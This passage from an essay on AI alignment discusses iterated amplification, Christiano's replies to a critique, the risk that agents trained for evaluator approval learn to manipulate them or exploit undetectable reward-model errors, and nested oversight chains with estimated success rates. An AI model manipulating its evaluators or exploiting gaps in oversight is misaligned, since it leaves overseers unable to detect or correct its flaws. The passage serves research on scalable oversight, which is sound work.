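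Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, but argued that harmful behaviour is caused by specific optimization pressures in the system. He planned to start with weak agents free of these pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. The critique replied that if developers train a system much smarter than its evaluators to win their approval, it will probably learn to manipulate them. Christiano accepted that such unaligned optimization would put the project "back to square one", and said that amplification works only if it can make agents more capable without introducing this kind of optimization. He thought the real disagreement was about how far difficult thinking can be split into small pieces, and hoped to settle it with experiments.

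The version with a distilled reward model seems more exposed to this objection than the answer-copying version, because every round trains an agent to get high scores, and that agent then helps produce the verdicts for the next round. If it has learned to write forecasts that merely look convincing, it will do the same as a helper, where people rely on it to catch such forecasts from others.

Another question in the critique is how quickly safety declines as a copy becomes less exact. A copy of a careful person that is only slightly less clever is probably still careful, but a copy that people cannot tell apart from the original may have any flaw that people cannot detect. Similarly, a reward model may agree with its tree on 98% of designs while the other 2% all share one dangerous fault, which the next agent would then learn to produce. The induction argument requires a bound on the errors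 that agents can exploit, and average agreement does not provide one.

Christiano did not expect perfect copies either. He wanted a smarter overseer with insight into the weaker agent's reasoning, and methods for finding the situations in which an agent is most likely to behave badly. He called both problems hard, but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about them.

### Longer chains of overseers

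IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a more recent theoretical analysis of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. If there are too few steps, a weak overseer faces a much more capable opponent, but each added step is another that can fail, and one failure can make the whole chain fail. The analysis calculates how many steps give the best chance of overall success.

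For a chain whose strongest model is 400 Elo points above its weakest, the estimated chance of success is 51.7% in a debate game and 13.5% in Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify hidden opponents. If the debate chain had five equally difficult steps, each would succeed about 88% of the time. These figures come from applying the theory to games in which the stronger model tries to defeat its overseer. They may be too pessimistic for helpers that don't work against their overseers, and they provide little evidence about how well a reward model copies verdicts. But they do not support the idea that adding steps will make a large gap in ability safe.

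Two of the 2025 experiments discussed earlier each cover part of the cycle. Wolf and colleagues retrained the agent and the reward model in every round but kept the same judge. Wen and colleagues added levels of critique but did not train the critics between levels.

Researchers could test the whole cycle by combining the two designs. A strong gold model's verdicts would count as correct, and weaker evaluators would judge outputs with help from the previous round's agent. After each round, the researchers would compare the tree's verdicts with the gold model's, and the reward model's scores with the tree's verdicts. They would repeat this for ten or more rounds to see whether the errors level off, using a single helper in some runs and several different helpers in others.
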